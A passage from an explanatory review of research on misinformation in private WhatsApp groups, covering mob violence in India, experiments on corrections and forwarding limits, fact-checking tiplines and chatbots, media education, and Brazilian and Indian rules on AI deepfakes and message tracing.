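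The copies had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. The real groups averaged 113 posts a day, only seven of them from party officials, so members mostly read one another's posts. This fits the idea that people listen to one another more than to a party. But members of the real groups also received far more messages and were more likely to look at each one, so Carney could not tell whether the sender's identity mattered or just the livelier conversation.

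These were not high-trust groups either. Most members probably did not know one another outside WhatsApp, and 93 percent of the participants did not identify as female. A group of neighbors might have a larger effect, or a smaller one because members already know one another's opinions.

Carney's results are compatible with those from Brazil. Giving up all WhatsApp videos removes material for both Lula and Bolsonaro, and the effects may largely cancel out, whereas joining one party's group adds material for only one side. The comparison suggests that one-sided exposure can sway undecided people even when they don't believe its falsehoods.

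### The child-kidnapping killings

A rumor can lead to a killing even if it has no effect on the average voter. If it persuades one person in 1,000 to join an attack, an experiment with 773 participants would probably include at most one such person. A town of 25,000 would have 25, which is enough for a mob.

In 2017 and 2018, rumors spread through India that strangers were kidnapping children. A mob in the village of Rainpada killed five men. The Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India* reports that the government kept no count of such killings. IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, counted 33 deaths in 69 incidents of mob violence between January 2017 and July 2018.

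Banaji and Bhat, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, put the deaths from child-abduction rumors at more than 40. Their team held focus groups with WhatsApp users in four Indian states in 2019, interviewed experts and analyzed forwarded messages. They found that in almost every documented case of mob violence, people had used WhatsApp or a similar service in at least three ways: to spread claims about the victims, to gather the mob quickly, and to circulate pictures of the attack afterwards. These pictures often caused more fear and violence.

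Banaji and Bhat separate these killings from attacks on minorities. Since 2012, Hindu vigilantes claiming to protect cows had attacked people they accused of possessing beef or smuggling cattle. Many of the victims were Muslims or Dalits, who belong to the lowest castes. In the kidnapping cases, Banaji and Bhat saw no clear pattern in the caste or religion of victims or attackers.

People's reasons for sharing the two kinds of message also differed. Prejudice and ideology, rather than ignorance or poor digital skills, drove most of the sharing that contributed to attacks on minorities. The people most likely to share such material were Hindu men from upper or middle castes who were comfortable with technology. They trusted a message because it agreed with what they already believed, regardless of its source. Teaching people to spot edited photographs would do little to stop someone who forwards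 a picture because he dislikes its subject.

Trust mattered more in the spread of kidnapping rumors. People shared them out of a general suspicion of strangers, a bond with the sender and what Banaji and Bhat call "extreme trust in the group". Some older users believed whatever a known member of the community forwarded. Others thought they had a civic duty to pass on warnings, even unverified ones, or wanted to be first with local news. Participants repeatedly said they would accept and pass on even a message that looked fake if they trusted the sender.

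This is some of the most direct evidence that trust can amplify deception, but it consists of people's own accounts of why they shared things, and focus groups cannot establish what proportion of forwards came from prejudice. Banaji and Bhat's funding from a WhatsApp research award is relevant because they conclude that commentators overestimate the role of communications technology and underestimate that of television, politicians' speeches and local conditions. But they also hold WhatsApp partly responsible for preventing further deaths.

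Their argument about television implies that a user who doubts a message and checks another source may find the same false claim on the news.

None of this required AI. Banaji and Bhat found that, among hundreds of messages, people noticed those that felt immediate or shocking. In 2018, someone who wanted to start a panic had to write a frightening text or find suitable footage. With current tools, the same person could fake a video of a kidnapping outside the local school. Parents would have more reason to believe it than a clip from an unfamiliar city, and less time to check it before a crowd gathered.

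### Correcting a rumor after an attack

Many people in India and Pakistan consider mob violence justified, and public approval can discourage governments from punishing it. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2024) tested whether correcting a rumor reduces that approval.

In late 2022, interviewers visited 1,800 Hindus in western Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 people in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Participants heard three invented news bulletins based on real attacks, using headphones so that relatives could not overhear. In each bulletin, a rumor spread on social media and a mob attacked the person accused. The Indian rumors were about a Muslim man abducting a Hindu woman to convert her, the transport of cow meat, and Muslims deliberately spreading COVID-19. The Pakistani rumors were about blasphemous posts, burning the Quran, and tearing down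 religious posters.

Some bulletins, chosen at random, went on to say that journalists had investigated the rumor and found it baseless. The correction was deliberately strong. In the Indian abduction story, it said that reporters from several television channels had spent a month interviewing police, eyewitnesses and neighbors.

Corrections reduced support for the attacks by 8 to 10 percent in India and 17 to 19 percent in Pakistan. They also made participants more willing to see the attackers punished, and worked about as well on those who distrusted the minority as on those who did not. Hearing that the police had arrested the mob made no difference in either country. Nordquist notes in a summary for the American Political Science Association that a real tweet against mob justice from former prime minister Imran Khan lowered support in Pakistan, but a similar one from Narendra Modi did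 not lower it in India.

Corrections generally made people's beliefs more accurate, but correcting the cow rumor did not reduce support for the violence. Some supporters may have seen the rumor as a pretext and approved of attacking the accused man anyway. Protecting cows is also closely tied to the ruling party's politics, so the correction may have sounded to them like an attack on their own side.

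Participants in both countries thought their neighbors supported the attacks more than they themselves did. In Pakistan, the average support they attributed to neighbors was nearly twice their own. People may have been attributing their own views to others out of embarrassment. But if their answers were sincere, many people privately oppose mob violence while believing their neighbors favor it, and that belief may make them afraid to intervene. Corrections also reduced the support people attributed to their neighbors.

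The study does not show that a fact-check could have saved the men in Rainpada. Participants heard the correction after the attack was over, and the researchers measured approval but, for ethical reasons, did not ask about willingness to take part. A mob can also form long before journalists finish a month of interviews. In the Uttar Pradesh groups that Garimella studied, many corrections were only a word or two long. A reply that short could come in time, but nobody has tested whether it would calm anyone down.

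### Mobilizing people who already agree

After Lula narrowly won Brazil's 2022 election, some supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, believing false claims of fraud, blocked highways and camped outside army bases. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Organizers had advertised bus rides to Brasília in WhatsApp and Telegram groups under the code name "Selma's party".

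False claims about the vote gave these people a motive, and many had heard those claims for months from Bolsonaro himself. In the final days, messages in the groups also gave departure times and pickup points. These details were true, so a fact-checker would have had nothing to correct. Without the groups, the same people might have been just as angry but stayed at home.

Garimella now questions whether misinformation is the main way WhatsApp influences politics. In *Misinformation on WhatsApp*, a lecture at a Duke University conference in April, Garimella (2026) reviewed the evidence on political behavior. According to the introduction to an interview with Garimella recorded at the conference, misinformation on WhatsApp "may not be doing what everyone assumed."

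Carney's experiment suggests one answer, which is ordinary conversation among supporters. It is also the only answer here with experimental evidence behind it.

Another possibility is that the groups get loyal supporters to act. An article for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) argues that much of the content in BJP groups, including party workers' selfies and birthday wishes to politicians, is meant to mobilize people who already back the party. The deactivation experiments would have missed this effect, since supporters can start knocking on doors without changing their opinions.

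Constant exposure to one-sided messages may also influence people. Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, found that much of the content in the 604 viral messages from an Indian village described earlier concerned national politics and overwhelmingly favored one side. Even if every message were accurate, the villagers would still get a lopsided picture of the country. This evidence doesn't show whether the messages changed their views.

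Hatred is hard to separate from misinformation. In *Political Manipulation of the Israel-Hamas Conflict on WhatsApp in India*, Garimella (2026) found an orchestrated campaign that used a foreign war to spread extreme anti-Muslim rhetoric, probably for electoral advantage. Some of the material was false, but a real photograph of an atrocity, posted with a comment blaming Muslims in general, may do as much damage as a fabricated one.

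If these alternatives matter more than falsehood, a deepfake of a candidate may change fewer votes than people fear, and fewer than AI that helps a party write to its volunteers or keep its groups active. This is an inference, and nobody has compared the two in real groups.

WhatsApp may also have little influence of its own. Bhat and Banaji (2026), in *Locating WhatsApp in Indian Politics*, criticize research that studies the app in isolation from India's history and other media. Nemani and Garimella matched WhatsApp messages to prime-time television stories, but cautioned that the match did not show which had influenced viewers. The deactivation experiments cannot settle this either, because someone who gives up WhatsApp videos for a month can still watch the same stories on television.

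## What limits deception in private groups without breaking encryption?

WhatsApp cannot read what a family group sends, so a measure that leaves encryption intact has to act on something other than the content, such as the forwarding button, or rely on members to act. Several of these measures have been properly tested, though almost always with ordinary falsehoods rather than AI-generated ones.

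### Forwarding limits and labels

A WhatsApp spokesperson told Vaid that the limits on forwarding had reduced the spread of "highly forwarded messages" by over 70 percent, but gave no dates or method. The figure presumably relies on WhatsApp's forwarding counter, which returns to zero when someone saves a video and sends it as a new message. Suppose 100 messages a day used to count as highly forwarded and only 30 do now, but another 20 spread as widely through saved and re-sent copies. WhatsApp would record a fall of 70 percent when the real fall was 50 percent.

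Forwarding limits also apply to true messages, so a fact-check that has passed through five forwards is as hard to send on as the rumor it corrects.

*Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024) cites a study which found that forwarding limits delay viral content but do not prevent it from quickly reaching a large network. The earlier model of spread helps explain this. A limit reduces how many groups each forwarder sends the message to, which lowers R, the average number of new groups reached from each group. The table's values are illustrative and assume 50 readers per group and no corrections.

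| Chance that a reader forwards the message | R if each forwarder picks two groups | R if each forwarder picks one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 percent | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The limit stops the less exciting message because each group then passes it to fewer than one new group on average. The more exciting message still spreads, but at the fifth step it reaches seven or eight new groups instead of 243. A frightening deepfake is likely to spread like the more exciting message, but slowing it gives fact-checkers more time.

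The "forwarded many times" label might also make readers more cautious, but none of the experiments on belief described earlier tested it. Neither forwarding limits nor the label affects a cloned-voice message sent directly to its target.

### Marks that show how a file was made

The maker of an AI tool can mark its output in several ways. A visible label appears in the image itself. Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, is a record attached to the file that shows which tool made it and whether anyone has altered it since. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect.

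| Mark | After an app compresses the file | After a screen recording |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Survives | Survives unless someone crops it out |
| Signed metadata | Usually lost | Lost |
| Invisible watermark | Often survives, but heavy compression weakens it | May survive |

Forwarding normally passes on the same file, so most of the damage to the marks happens when someone first sends it. These entries are inferred from how the marks work. There seems to be no published test that tracked marked files through a series of WhatsApp groups.

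A watermark that survives is useful only if something checks for it. WhatsApp could have the recipient's phone check and show a label, without the company learning the result. But anyone can avoid the label by using a tool that adds no watermark, and relatives who get used to seeing labels may assume an unlabeled video is real. A cheapfake would also go unlabeled, since its footage is genuine.

### Tiplines and claim matching

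Tiplines, such as the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's, don't break encryption because users choose what to send them. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) studied older tiplines that members of Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organizations, ran during state elections. They analyzed 580 text messages that 451 people sent between March and May 2021. Many of the messages were about COVID-19, and the study did not look for AI-made content.

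Fact-checkers took an average of 2.92 days to publish an answer, and 94 percent of answers appeared within four days. The study's averages for each language, including 2.15 days for English and 3.2 for Telugu, imply a slightly lower overall figure of about 2.6 days. In the earlier illustration, only one reader in eight saw the fact-check in time when it took three days.

About two thirds of the messages received no verdict because they were out of scope, too vague or impossible to verify. Fact-checkers rated 138 of the other 196 false or partly false and 58, nearly a third, true. Somebody had doubted those true messages, and confirming them helps people tell true from false as much as debunking does.

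Claim matching can remove the wait. Software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two versions of a rumor get similar numbers even if their wording differs. When a new message matches an old one, the tipline can return the existing fact-check immediately. Fact-checkers had already debunked 38 percent of the false viral items from the Indian village described earlier, so perfect matching could have answered those without delay.

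Matching messages to existing fact-checks works fairly well for reworded text, but a new deepfake has no earlier fact-check to match. If someone uses AI to invent a new event for every district, fact-checkers have to investigate each one.

Shahi and Hale also found that no user had claims checked by more than one organization, so each organization seems to have its own audience. The organizations would need to share their fact-checks to get the full benefit of matching. A tipline also replies only to the person who asked. That person still has to post the answer in the group, which may mean correcting the relative who sent the video.

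### Fact-checking chatbots

A chatbot can assess a rumor in seconds, even one that no fact-checker has seen. Lim's experiment tested whether people would follow a chatbot's verdicts. The 527 participants in Singapore saw 16 headlines in mock WhatsApp chats with a fact-checking bot, which labeled each one true or false. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. The bot attributed its verdict to a government website, the newspaper *The Straits Times* or an AI system, or gave no source.

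| Who supposedly checked the headline | How often participants followed the label | Stated trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 68 percent | 4.51 |
| News outlet | 61 percent | 5.01 |
| Government | 58 percent | 5.45 |
| Nobody named | 61 percent | Not asked |

Participants said they trusted AI least but followed it most. Many of the headlines concerned government policies, and Lim suggests that AI seemed more objective, while the government was in effect checking claims about itself.

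Participants judged 71 percent of the correctly labeled headlines correctly, but only 47 percent of the wrongly labeled ones. At those rates, people using a chatbot that was right nine times in ten would judge about 69 percent of headlines correctly. It is unclear how much of an improvement that would be, because every headline had a label and the study did not test people without a chatbot. Participants also saw only text headlines, and checking a video is a different task.

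The errors matter more when the checker is an AI. Participants did best with correct AI labels and worst with incorrect ones. A count of the false and misleading answers that Ekō got from chatbots before Brazil's 2026 election therefore understates the problem.

### Group rules written with AI

A rule against unverified news can make it easier to object to a message, as the British interviews suggested. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) looked at whether AI could help administrators write such rules. They asked 20 administrators in India to use Meta AI to draft rules for their own WhatsApp groups, then showed them mock-ups of an assistant that would read a group's messages, report problems and suggest responses.

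Administrators of large, formal groups liked the AI's help. One said it took seconds to produce rules that would have taken an hour or two to think through. The administrator of a support group for people with albinism, which affects eyesight, had not thought of asking members to keep voice messages short and clear, and he adopted the idea.

Administrators of family and friends' groups saw little use for AI-written rules. One deleted Meta AI's suggested line that members should "support each other through thick and thin" because relatives take that for granted. Another expected his friends to mock him for posting rules at all. AI-written rules therefore appeal least to the groups where members find it hardest to correct one another.

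Almost all the administrators objected to letting an assistant read messages about politics or health, and many felt they had no right to agree on other members' behalf. They were more relaxed about links to news articles and videos, and some wanted the assistant to fact-check those. One said he would worry less if all the processing took place on his phone. Processing messages there would also preserve the privacy that encryption provides, whereas an assistant that sent them to a company's servers could expose them to the company.

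Nayak and colleagues did not measure whether group rules reduce falsehoods. Their participants were college-educated and aged 20 to 40, while a family group's administrator may be the uncle who forwards the most messages. Administrators can also punish the wrong person. Vaid interviewed a 19-year-old from Mumbai who was thrown out of his family's group for pointing out disinformation.

### Media education

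*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) reports that an hour of training did not significantly improve the ability of adults in the Indian state of Bihar to identify misinformation. During the 2019 general election, researchers trained some of the study's 1,224 participants in person, explaining how to verify a story and going through corrections of false ones. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

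*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar et al., 2025) describes a much longer program that Badrinathan and three colleagues later ran in the same state. In 583 villages, 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 took either a course on health misinformation or, as a comparison, classes in conversational English. The misinformation course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. A state government agency offered it as an official course.

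Pupils who took the course scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group at telling true information from false and deciding what to share, so a typical pupil did better than about 63 percent of that group. Four months later, the researchers questioned 2,059 pupils again and found that most of the gain remained. The pupils were also better at judging political news, by 0.31 standard deviations, although the course had covered only health.

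The students' parents improved too, which is the most relevant result for family groups. Students seem able to pass on what they learned at school, even though deference keeps many young people from correcting their elders. These conversations presumably took place at home, without other older relatives listening.

The longer course gave pupils six times as much teaching as the adults got, but it also differed in age group, subject and setting, so the comparison does not show that length caused the difference in results. Only one pupil in ten owned a phone, and the researchers measured pupils' judgments in a survey, not what they forwarded in chats. Overall, the course did not make pupils more willing to act against misinformation, though it had some effect on boys. It also did not teach pupils to recognize AI-made media.

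Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that some politicians who would have to approve such courses benefit from misinformation, and that the courses would not reach adults who have already left school. Badrinathan plans a further study in Brazilian public schools to find out which teaching method works best.

### Code words and calling back

In 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase that would expose someone impersonating a relative. The US Federal Trade Commission tells people not to trust a caller's voice, and to call the supposed relative on a number they already know or ask another relative.

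Both methods work no matter how good the clone is. Someone can copy a daughter's voice from videos she has posted, but those videos do not include the code word. The methods can still fail if a frightened mother forgets to use them or accepts the excuse that her daughter has lost her phone. If someone has typed the code word into the family group, anyone who takes over a member's account can also find it.

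Nobody seems to have tested how often families who receive this advice follow it in an emergency. Researchers could recruit families who agree to receive a simulated request for money, give half of them the advice, and send the request to all of them months later.

Calling the sender to check does not help when a real contact has forwarded a deceptive message. If a woman phones her cousin about the pensions video, he will truthfully confirm that he sent it.

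### Brazil's election rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes detailed campaign rules and judges cases under them. It extended those rules to AI in *Resolução nº 23.732* (TSE, 2024). Since then, campaigns have had to label images, audio and video that they make or alter with AI, and may not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*). The court's general rules (TSE, 2019), as amended, also prohibit using technology to fabricate or doctor media to spread falsehoods about candidates or the election, which covers cheapfakes as well.

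In March 2026, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added several provisions:

- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or republish new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The judges approved this ban unanimously, according to Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*.
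- If manipulation is too difficult for the accuser to prove, a judge may require the accused to show how they used AI and that the information is true.
- Once the court has ordered the removal of an item and platforms know of the order, they must also remove copies of it.
- AI services may not recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks.

Boselli and colleagues welcome the rule for AI services but have reservations about the length of the polling-day ban and about shifting the burden of proof.

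These rules mostly don't apply inside closed networks. The resolution exempts messages that an individual sends consensually, in private or in a group with restricted membership, from the rules on election propaganda. The polling-day ban therefore covers the campaign that first publishes a deepfake of a candidate, but not a woman who forwards it to her family the night before the vote.

The exemption does not cover everything campaigns do in private chats. In its separate rules on electoral offenses, TSE (2026) treats spreading falsehoods for or against a candidate through messaging services as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, as abuse of power. Cases in between are harder, such as a volunteer who sends party material to a neighborhood group of 800 people. According to The Rio Times (2026), legal experts warn that the rules leave private messaging in a gray zone and that the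 fines are too low to deter abuse.

AP reports that Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), ruling on September 1 in the case over Jair Bolsonaro's avatar, adopted a definition of deepfakes that includes realistic depictions of fictional people. An invented supporter such as "Dona Maria" can therefore count as a deepfake in a campaign advertisement, while an obvious cartoon of a real candidate does not. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) adds that the ban applies only to election propaganda.

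The ruling could affect more than 50 pending cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that researchers found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, and that such decisions increased by 356 percent in 2026. These figures don't measure how many deepfakes were made.

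### India's labeling and traceability rules

India regulates AI-made content year-round, not just during campaigns. Amendments to its Information Technology Rules that took effect in February 2026 cover realistic AI-made pictures, audio and video. Services that generate such content must label it and, where feasible, embed a permanent record of its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-made, check the answer and label the upload if it is. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to comply with an official order to remove unlawful content.

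These duties suit public posts, but WhatsApp cannot check what a user declares about an encrypted video, and a record embedded in the file may not survive compression. The amendments might still reduce the number of unlabeled fakes that people find on open platforms and share in their groups.

India's 2021 traceability rule applies to private messages. A court or an authorized official can order a large messaging service to identify the first person in India who sent a particular message. The order must concern a serious offense, such as one against public order or a sexual crime, and officials cannot use it if a less intrusive method would work. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, and its lawyer told the court in 2024 that the service would leave India if it had to break encryption.

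### Should anyone trace or scan private messages?

The case for tracing a message to its original sender is strongest after a killing. During the child-kidnapping panic of 2017 and 2018, the police could arrest members of a mob, but it was hard to find whoever had started the rumor because the messages were encrypted and didn't name the original sender. Supporters of the tracing rule argue that it reveals one person's identity, and only after an order, without exposing everyone's conversations. They also expect people to be more careful about inventing rumors if the police can identify the source.

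WhatsApp says that it cannot know in advance which message the police will ask about, so it would have to keep a record that could link every message to its first sender. Such a record would expose a journalist's source or a critic of the government as readily as someone who starts a riot.

Tracing would often lead to the wrong person, too. In the pensions example, the first sender on WhatsApp was the man in the cricket club, who did not make the deepfake. If the system identified files by a digital fingerprint, anyone who trimmed a second from the video would become the first sender of a new file. A skilled propagandist could also avoid detection by using a foreign number, and the police could end up questioning someone who shared the video because he believed it.

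Scanning is meant to stop a message before it spreads. The phone would compare each file with a list of known fakes before encrypting it, and could block or report a match. This would catch recycled hoaxes but miss new deepfakes. Detecting those would require software on the phone that judges whether unfamiliar content is AI-made.

Software that flags AI fakes would raise mostly false alarms, because AI fakes are rare. For example, if a hypothetical million messages included 500 AI fakes, and the software caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everything else, it would flag 450 fakes and almost 10,000 genuine messages. About 96 percent of its warnings would be wrong. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of genuine messages, more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

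Garimella, whose research relies on people donating their chats, opposes weakening encryption. He told Vaid that governments might use misinformation on WhatsApp as a reason to break its encryption. Security specialists object to scanning files on the phone for a related reason. Scanning leaves the encryption in place, but a government could add a protest song or an opposition leaflet to the list of forbidden files.

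Shahi and Hale describe a milder proposal, by Reis and colleagues, in which the phone checks images against a list of images that fact-checkers have already debunked. Reis and colleagues had found that false images kept circulating in public WhatsApp groups in India and Brazil after fact-checkers had debunked them. If the phone showed the result only to its owner, a niece could learn that her uncle's picture was an old hoax without anyone else learning that she had received it. A government could still demand additions to the list, or demand that phones report matches, so the design would protect privacy only as long as WhatsApp could refuse.
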